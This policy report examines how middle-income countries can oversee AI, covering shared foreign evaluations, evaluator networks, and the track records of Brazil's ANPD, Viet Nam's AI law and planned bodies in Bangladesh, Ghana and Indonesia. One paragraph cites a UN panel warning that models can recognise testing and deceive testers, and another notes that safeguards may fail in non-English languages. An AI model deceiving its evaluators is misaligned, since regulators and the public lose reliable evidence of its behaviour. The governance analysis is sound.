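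The brief appeared just before an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop the framework within a year. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. The pools would help little with black-box tests, where model fees are a small part of the cost, but they would help countries that want to adapt open models.

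Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She would make the power to cut off a model a condition of sale. Developer liability would make it safer for small countries to rely on foreign evaluations, because their citizens would not bear the whole loss if a regulator trusted a poor test. But developers might forgo sales to Barbados rather than accept Mottley's condition, because the country has fewer than 300,000 people.

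### What foreign tests miss

There is strong evidence that tests made in other countries often ignore local languages and uses. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* cites a Microsoft Research mapping in which many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Few tests in these languages examine a particular use, such as a health service that gives pregnancy advice in Tagalog. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* adds that widely used benchmarks reflect Western assumptions about what safety means.

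This is a reason to add local tests rather than to reject foreign ones. A model's ability to find flaws in banking software depends little on the district where the bank lends, and an institute with specialists and access to a version without safeguards will measure that ability far better than a bank supervisor could. But a criminal may get past a safeguard in Swahili that would stop him in English. So the local regulator can rely on the foreign report for what the model is able to do, and should check whether the safeguards hold in local languages.

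The testing country may also keep its results to itself. It may want to hide a method of attack or protect the commercial interests of a domestic developer, and sometimes a contract forbids disclosure. The institutes often have less to share than outsiders suppose. The UN panel found in its July 2026 report that government experts mainly receive whatever test data developers choose to share (Citizen Digital, *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*). The panel also warns that models can recognise when they are being tested and deceive the tester. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to Onmanorama's summary (2026).

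A borrowing country may therefore be relying on an institute that relies on the developer. Before using a report, the country should ask which parts the institute tested itself and which it took from the company. Asking this takes no engineering skill, and if the institute refuses to answer, the country has reason to give the report less weight.

Relying on foreign evaluations could also remove a country's reason to build its own skill. A finance ministry that gets free reports from London will wonder why it should hire testers. Switzerland's use of auditors carries a similar risk. The African medicines regulators are the best counterexample, because they reached level 3 in a system that encouraged them to use foreign reviews. They still had to inspect factories and pharmacies, which gave their staff work to learn from. An AI regulator that uses foreign reports on cyberattacks should likewise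 test local lending systems itself.

### A network or a single overseer

Konstantinos Komaitis supports the first part of the Finnish and Norwegian call but doubts the need for a new institution. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) draws on the history of internet security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a centre to coordinate the response. The centre did not become a world authority. Countries, companies and universities formed their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them so they could exchange warnings.

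He wants the same for AI, with evaluation centres in many countries and results from London and Nairobi that anyone can compare. An evaluator in Nairobi may notice a problem with language or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss. The centres would need common standards, secure ways to share sensitive findings, accreditation and controlled access to models. Accreditation would do roughly what WHO's maturity levels do for medicines regulators, but no such grade exists yet for AI evaluators.

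Several independent evaluators are more likely to find a fault than a single overseer. Suppose an evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a certain fault. Three evaluators working independently would all miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), while a single overseer would miss it 40% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the three use the same set of questions, because they will then tend to miss the same faults. Shared software and common reporting formats don't cause this problem, so a network should standardise those first and let evaluators use different tests.

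The comparison with the internet is weaker on access to models. Network operators joined FIRST because a worm in one network could reach their own, so they gained directly from sharing. A developer gains much less from opening its model to an evaluator in Nairobi, and Komaitis acknowledges that a few companies control most of the computing power, expertise and access. An international body might bargain with them better than 40 small centres could, if the United States and China supported it. Small countries also lack the staff to follow many networks at once. According to allAfrica, 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI governance in July were discussing AI with others for the first time.

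Middle-income countries do not need to wait for that dispute to end. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes a new network for developing countries that plans to work on evaluation methods, with Microsoft offering infrastructure and data. Microsoft's help could speed up the work, but members should not use it to test the company's own products. A few bank supervisors who share a language could start smaller, with a common set of loan applications and an agreement to tell each other when a model fails on them. Kiswahili would be a good first choice, since Kenya and Tanzania both use it and Kenyan staff have already annotated one set of answers.

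## What have the new AI oversight bodies achieved so far?

Countries can share evaluations only if each has an office able to use them. In many middle-income countries that office is new, and in some it hasn't opened. Brazil's data protection agency has operated for six years and has issued orders against foreign companies. Viet Nam's AI law took effect in March 2026, but the first deadlines for the riskiest systems fall in 2027. Bangladesh, Ghana and Indonesia had announced AI bodies that did not yet exist in April 2026, according to Chowdhury and Das.

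| Country | Legal basis | Hold over foreign developers | Staff and money | Independence from ministers | Completed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Data protection law of 2018; AI bill still before the lower house in November 2026 | Can stop them using Brazilians' personal data | 157 civil servants in 2025; 213 temporary and 200 permanent posts approved; larger budget for 2026 | Directors serve fixed terms; the agency has ties to the justice ministry but decides its own cases | Orders to Meta and X in 2024; no penalty case finished in 2025 |
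| Viet Nam | AI law of December 2025 | Can suspend systems; providers of high-risk ones need a local contact | The law sets no figure for either | None: the science ministry answers to the government | Detailed rules and a list of 46 high-risk systems |
| Bangladesh | National policy of early 2026 | Planned impact assessments for high-risk systems | About a dozen officials on loan likely for one of seven bodies | The plan includes an independent committee | Nothing by April 2026 |
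| Ghana | Strategy, with cabinet approval since February 2026 | None under the strategy alone | No office to staff in April 2026 | No office yet | Nothing by April 2026 |
| Indonesia | Strategy of 2020; older internet rules | Can block a service | No ethics council to staff in April 2026 | Government officials act directly | Blocked Grok for three weeks in January 2026 |

Brazil and Indonesia, the two countries that made a foreign developer change its behaviour, both used laws that were not written for AI.

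### Brazil: an agency with a record

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' data and would get a central role under the country's AI bill. Its first six years show how long a new body takes to become an ordinary regulator. According to its annual report, *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), the agency began work in November 2020 inside the office of Brazil's president. It had 36 appointed posts and no staff of its own, so it borrowed everyone from other public bodies. No other authority had to approve its decisions, but the presidency supplied its budget and administration.

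The agency became a separate legal body in 2022 and a full regulatory agency in September 2025. Its civil service staff grew from 50 in 2021 to 157 in 2025, and contractors and interns brought the total to 218, according to an ANPD presentation. In 2025 it ran a selection process to hire 213 temporary staff, who were due to start in 2026 and can stay for up to five years. The law that confirmed the agency's new status also created 200 permanent specialist posts.

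Filling those posts is slow. In May 2026 the agency asked the government for permission to hire all 200 (MLex, *Brazil data agency seeks to hold public service exam*, 2026). A month later the government allowed it to recruit 50, who should start in early 2027 (MLex, *Brazil's ANPD gets approval to hold new public service exam*, 2026). The first specialists on permanent contracts should therefore arrive more than six years after the agency opened.

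ANPD staff should at least be paid no worse than staff at other Brazilian regulators. Presidência da República's *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026) puts the agency's careers on the same pay table as those of the regulators for aviation, electricity, telecommunications and medicines. Botswana's central bank has no such arrangement and must follow general government pay. The Brazilian table won't match what a software company offers, but an AI office inside the ANPD would not have to negotiate its own pay scale.

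Borrowed staff tend to return to their home institutions. The ANPD reported turnover of 27.6% in 2025, which met its target of staying below 35%. If that figure counts only departures, a team of six has an 86% chance of losing at least one member within a year. At the 10% exit rate of central banks' risk staff, the chance is just under half. The temporary contracts should help, since people who sign up for as long as five years are less likely to leave after one.

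The agency also had trouble spending its money. It completed about a third of the purchases it had planned for 2025, and just under half by value, against a target of at least 80%. The ANPD said some of the unfinished purchases were nearly complete at the end of the year. Buying a testing platform or hiring an audit firm takes officials who can write a tender, and an agency without them can't make use of a larger budget.

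**Penalties and orders.** The ANPD finished three penalty cases in 2023, which took an average of 474 days, and six in 2024, which took an average of 609 days, more than twice its 288-day baseline. It finished none in 2025. It was much quicker with Meta and X because a preventive order takes effect at once and gives the company a reason to cooperate, while a penalty requires a charge, a defence and a decision first.

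An AI regulator should probably learn to write good orders before it tries to impose large fines. But orders work best against something a company has not yet done or can easily stop. An order can stop the shopkeeper's bank from using its loan system next month, but it does nothing about the loans the bank refused last year.

She could take her complaint to the ANPD if the bank failed to answer her in time. The agency would then have to decide whether to put her case ahead of its other work. In September 2025 the government also put the ANPD in charge of enforcing a new law to protect children online, which covers age checks, parental supervision, games and advertising. The agency put AI governance on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026, according to MLex's *Brazil's Data Protection Authority updates regulatory agenda for 2025–2026* (2025). But it completed neither of the two new publications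 that it had planned for 2025 under that agenda.

Brazil's ANPD has launched a pilot sandbox for AI and data protection, partly to build its own technical skill. This is the gradualists' method, and the ANPD is one of the few bodies trying it that also has the authority to enforce a law afterwards.

**Leadership and the AI bill.** The president of Brazil chooses the ANPD's five directors, Congress approves them, and they serve fixed terms, currently of five years. This protects them better than the arrangements in many countries whose bank supervisors did badly on independence, but it doesn't guarantee that the seats are filled. The terms of the agency's president and another long-serving director were due to end on 6 November and 15 December 2026. In July, Santiago (2026) reported for the news service MLex that there was no guarantee successors would be in place by the end of the year. Temporary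 appointees could cover the gap, but a temporary director who hopes for a full term has a reason not to annoy the government.

The AI bill has stalled. The Senate passed a version in December 2024 under which the ANPD would coordinate the sector regulators. In July 2026 Congress put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 5 November. The bill would also require developers to pay the holders of rights in the works they use, which gives foreign companies a large financial reason to oppose it.

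The delay has hurt Brazil less than it seems, because the ANPD has gained staff and status in the meantime. It will be a better coordinator in 2027 than it would have been in 2024, when it had 141 civil servants and no career track of its own.

### Viet Nam: a ministry with a new law

Viet Nam did the opposite, passing a law before it set up the system to enforce it. According to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law*, the government asked the science ministry in late August 2025 to draft an AI law, and the ministry published a draft in late September. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December, less than four months after the government's request.

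*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026) sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. The provider, which is whoever puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, decides which category applies. For medium- and high-risk systems, the provider must prepare a file explaining the choice and notify the science ministry through an online portal before the system goes into use. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside assessor, and the provider may assess the rest itself. Officials inspect high-risk systems periodically, check a sample of medium-risk ones and look at low-risk ones mainly after an incident or complaint.

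This requires much less of the ministry than licensing would. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a law firm's account of the detailed rules of April 2026, the portal automatically issues an identification code when a provider sends its notification, without anyone in the ministry having to read the file first. The risk is that a bank presents the code to customers as an approval.

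The law covers the shopkeeper's case fairly directly. The prime minister's list of high-risk systems took effect in August. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 systems, including 31 in transport and two in banking. One of the banking entries covers credit scoring and automatic lending decisions that no credit officer independently approves. If her bank refuses everyone below a cutoff without a person checking, its system is probably on the list. The bank could get off the list by having an officer approve each decision, but an officer who rushed through 200 approvals a day would satisfy the wording about as well as a careful one. To detect this, an examiner would have to ask how often the officers disagree with the system.

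If a listed system causes damage even though the bank ran it properly, the bank must still compensate the victim. The bank can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to their contract. Minimalists should like this rule because it gives the bank a reason to demand evidence that the ministry might never get from a foreign supplier.

**Access to foreign models.** A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Viet Nam. If the system needs outside certification, the provider must have an office or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins point out that the detailed rules don't make clear how these requirements apply to services sold across the border, which is how most banks would use an American model.

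The classification rules also do not cover AI models outside a particular system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. A frontier model that nobody in Viet Nam has built into a product therefore has no risk category, however dangerous it is.

The law does little to give the ministry access to a model's internals. Providers don't have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms, parameters or trade secrets in their ordinary reports to the state. In an inspection they must hand over technical files, system logs and training data, within the limits of intellectual property law. Another article requires officials to protect any source code they receive, so the drafters seem to have expected them to receive it sometimes. A developer's lawyers would cite the first provision to resist disclosure, and an inspector would cite the other two to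 seek it. Until a case settles the matter, the ministry can count on getting logs and files, which are enough to check local use and to partly assess a developer's evidence.

The duty to notify took effect with the law in March 2026, but by June the portal had not opened and the government had not announced any other official way to notify. Guidance on how to assess a system was also pending. The law leaves the size of fines to the government.

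High-risk systems in health, education or finance that were running before 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027 to comply. Existing systems in other sectors have until 1 March 2027, as do systems that start within six months of that August date. A bank that launched its loan system on 14 August got six months longer than one that launched two days later. Hardly any of the duties on listed systems have fallen due, so the absence of penalties so far is not evidence of weakness. The ministry may suspend an existing system before its deadline if it finds a risk of serious harm. How it uses that power will be an earlier sign of whether it can supervise.

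Việt Nam's AI law lists developing national AI infrastructure and punishing violations as state tasks in the same article, and the science ministry leads on both. The ministry also encourages international companies to invest in research, training and AI infrastructure, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment* (2026). Many bank supervisors have a similar mix of promotion and enforcement duties, which IMF assessors count as a weakness. The law also creates a fund for AI infrastructure, research, companies and training, but doesn't name inspection among the fund's priorities.

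In September, reporters asked Vietnam's science ministry about calls from OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI development. It replied that the country's rules were sufficient, according to Việt Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026). The ministry's research institute said that legal responsibility stays with people however autonomous a system becomes. That principle is sound for assigning blame after an accident, but it doesn't help officials find out beforehand whether a model will cause one.

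Officials may learn more from testing. Companies can now test generative AI systems made in Viet Nam in a legal sandbox that gives them some protection, according to Việt Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026). This will give officials a close view of domestic products. They would learn more about the models banks are most likely to use if they also tested local products built on imported models.

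### Bangladesh, the hard case

Ghana's October 2023 strategy promised a Responsible AI Office and Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an AI Ethics Council, but neither body existed in April 2026. Indonesia suffered a major breach of its National Data Centre in 2024 and was introducing facial recognition for the police without a legal framework. Even without the council, Indonesian officials blocked Grok in January 2026 and obtained a written promise from X. The council would probably have added little to that response, but it might have raised questions about the police's use of facial recognition.

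Bangladesh has the most ambitious plan of the three and the fewest resources to carry it out. Besides the seven regulatory bodies, its policy proposes compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and a national large language model. An independent oversight committee would have quasi-judicial powers to hear and rule on cases. The country's income per person is about $2,800, and only 38% of its rural population uses the internet.

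In Bangladesh, the committee that rules on cases would depend on others to gather its evidence. An impact assessment describes a system before its release and is usually written by the company that wants to release it. To check one, the committee would need logs from the deployer and a black-box test, and it would rely on one of the other six bodies or an outside expert for both. Even with all its functions in one organization, Brazil's agency took an average of 609 days to finish penalty cases in 2024.

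Dividing a small number of specialists among seven bodies also leaves each team vulnerable to departures. Suppose Bangladesh managed to hire 14 machine-learning specialists and gave two to each body. If each specialist had a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, there would be a 7% chance that at least one body lost both. At the turnover rate Brazil's agency reported, the chance would be 43%. A single team of 14 would lose about four people at that rate and could carry on with the remaining ten or so.

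Any two of the seven bodies can also disagree about which of them is responsible. If the shopkeeper lived in Dhaka, she might be able to take a claim to the central bank, the data authority or the oversight committee, and each could reasonably suggest that she try another first.

The plan gives each ministry that gets a body a reason to support the policy, and its independent committee could protect decisions from the ministers who fund the other six bodies. Bangladesh could keep that protection at much lower cost by creating only the committee and letting existing regulators bring cases to it. Chowdhury and Das recommend a single well-funded regulator, which would also reduce the number of bodies.

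### What copying the EU asks of a small agency

The European Union's AI Act influenced several of these plans. In the 2026 Cambridge survey, 42% of financial authorities used the Act as a reference. Viet Nam took much of its law's conceptual framework from the Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. Using a foreign law as a reference can mean only borrowing its definitions, but shared definitions are useful because a bank that exports services to Europe can then classify its systems once.

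The difficulty is that the Act depends on many things already being in place. The table compares these in the EU and in Viet Nam, which copied much of the Act and has the best documented results.

| What the law relies on | In the EU | In Viet Nam |
|---|---|---|
| A list of high-risk uses | In the Act itself | A separate decision, in force five and a half months after the law |
| Methods for judging a system | Technical standards, which missed their deadline and now have a target of late 2026 | Guidance still pending in June 2026 |
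| A place to register systems | A European database | A portal that had not opened in June 2026 |
| Enforcers | An AI Office with about 140 staff, and national authorities | The science ministry, other ministries and the provinces |
| Fines | In the Act, up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches | For the government to set later |

Viet Nam adapted rules as well as copying them. A provider can use technical documents that it wrote to an equivalent international standard, and can include in its AI file the privacy assessment it already has to do. This saves work for companies and the officials who read the files. The law also encourages cooperation on recognising assessments made abroad, which could eventually save more work, though recognition carries risks.

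By a rough calculation, a small agency can handle the routine work. If providers send 600 notifications a year and an official spends four hours on each, that takes 2,400 hours. Inspecting 30 systems a year, with two people spending two 40-hour weeks on each, would take another 4,800. At 1,600 working hours per person, the agency would need four and a half full-time staff. Even the dozen borrowed officials in Bangladesh could do this if they had no other duties and knew what to look for.

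But the same officials would also have to write guidance, answer providers who can't classify their own systems, approve and monitor the outside assessors, and deal with incident reports. In Viet Nam a company must report an urgent incident within 72 hours, so somebody has to be on call to read the report. An agency that copies the whole scheme will probably do the paperwork first, because paperwork has deadlines and inspections can be postponed, and this is one way that rules advance faster than supervision.

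A small agency could copy fewer rules without losing much. The most useful ones for the shopkeeper require the bank to keep logs and let the regulator inspect and suspend a system. Rules on general-purpose models can wait until the country can obtain the evidence to apply them or use the findings of an authority that has that evidence.

### A new body or the existing regulators

Governments have used two designs for AI oversight, and most have mixed them. In the first, a new central body writes and enforces the AI rules for the whole economy. In the second, each existing regulator supervises AI in its own sector, and a coordinator supplies advice, common methods and perhaps a shared technical team.

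Experience in financial supervision suggests that a new body will struggle in its early years. Bank supervisors' main problems are weak independence and a lack of resources, and a new office usually starts with less independence and fewer resources than a central bank has. The ANPD began with borrowed staff and a borrowed budget, and took almost five years to become a full agency. That is a respectable pace, about as long as central banks have taken to use AI well and slightly faster than Rwanda's medicines regulator took to reach the WHO's third maturity level.

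Standalone banking supervisors were more likely than central banks to have deployed supervisory technology, possibly because they didn't compete with other departments for money. An AI regulator with its own budget may have the same advantage, if the law protects that budget. Viet Nam's science ministry has the authority of a central body but lacks this advantage, because it also has to fund research, industry and investment.

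India has chosen the second design. Its November 2025 governance guidelines leave enforcement to existing regulators and propose a coordinating group, with the country's AI Safety Institute giving technical advice. This has let agencies act early. The central bank has issued advisories on Mythos, the cybersecurity agency has obtained the model, and the telecoms regulator has proposed incident reporting. In Kenya, too, an existing regulator, the data protection commissioner, suspended Worldcoin using a law unrelated to AI.

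Existing regulators already have powers, pay scales and working relationships with firms that a new body would take years to acquire. But extra duties weaken a supervisor that is already short of staff, as happened to many banking supervisors and may now be happening to the ANPD. Relying on existing regulators also leaves gaps, because no sector regulator is responsible for an employer's recruitment software or a chatbot that people use at home, and a coordinator that can only advise will not fill them.

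Brazil's bill would address both problems by making the ANPD, which has its own enforcement powers, the coordinator. The central bank would examine the shopkeeper's bank, and the ANPD could act where no other regulator was responsible. The arrangement depends on the central bank accepting a younger, smaller agency as coordinator. It also gives a lot of work to one agency that is already enforcing two laws.

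Under any design, a government can avoid the worst result by keeping its few specialists in one team. That team can sit in the central bank, the data protection agency or a new office, and the government should choose the host with the strongest legal protection and the best pay. Each sector regulator then needs only an official who knows when to call the team.

### Is the shortage one of income?

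Poverty isn't the whole explanation, because richer places don't have fully equipped AI authorities either. Chowdhury and Das point to the many EU member states that were late in naming their enforcement bodies. This is weaker evidence of a skills shortage than it seems, because ministers can name an authority without any engineers. The delays suggest disputes between ministries over who gets the job, which also happen in poorer countries.

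The EU's spending on training provides better evidence. The European Commission is paying for a project in which UNESCO and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure help national authorities learn to supervise AI. The Netherlands is one of the richest countries in the EU and has long had capable regulators. Participants in the project's expert meeting in May 2025 stressed that new legal powers would not be enough. UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025) contains their papers.

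In the same volume, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, explains why AI itself may be hard to supervise. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants can specify a machine completely, trace how one part affects another, and set a finite goal such as preventing a crash. An AI model's behaviour comes from its training in ways that even its developer often can't explain, and it changes with the context in which people use it. Money doesn't remove this difficulty, so a supervisor in The Hague faces it as much as one in Dhaka.

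Zandermann's argument is right about frontier models but overstated for most of a sector regulator's work. An examiner does not need to understand a bank's model to measure whether the bank treats two districts differently. Zandermann himself bases part of his alternative on financial market supervision, where authorities also work without complete knowledge.

He proposes seven elements, including monitoring units, networks of outside experts, early warnings, and a library of past cases and how authorities handled them. Adopting all seven would overwhelm a small agency, just as applying the whole EU Act would. But he would let new supervisors begin with two inexpensive steps, putting named officials in charge and starting the case library.

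Headcounts also suggest that income isn't decisive. Brazil's agency had more civil servants in 2025 than the roughly 140 people in the EU's AI Office, though their work covered far more than AI. But richer governments can concentrate money on the scarcest specialists. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million (roughly $125 million) in 2023, which is more than Rwanda needs for its five-year AI policy. Rwanda's Responsible AI Office had not opened by April 2026.

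The shortage therefore has two causes, which affect different tasks. People who can design evaluations of frontier models are rare everywhere, and other governments and technology companies will usually outbid a middle-income country for them. Officials who can read a bank's logs, order a test and follow up a complaint are common, and bank supervisors in most middle-income countries already employ some. Where an agency lacks these officials too, the cause is more often an unapproved post or an unopened office, which the country's own government can fix.
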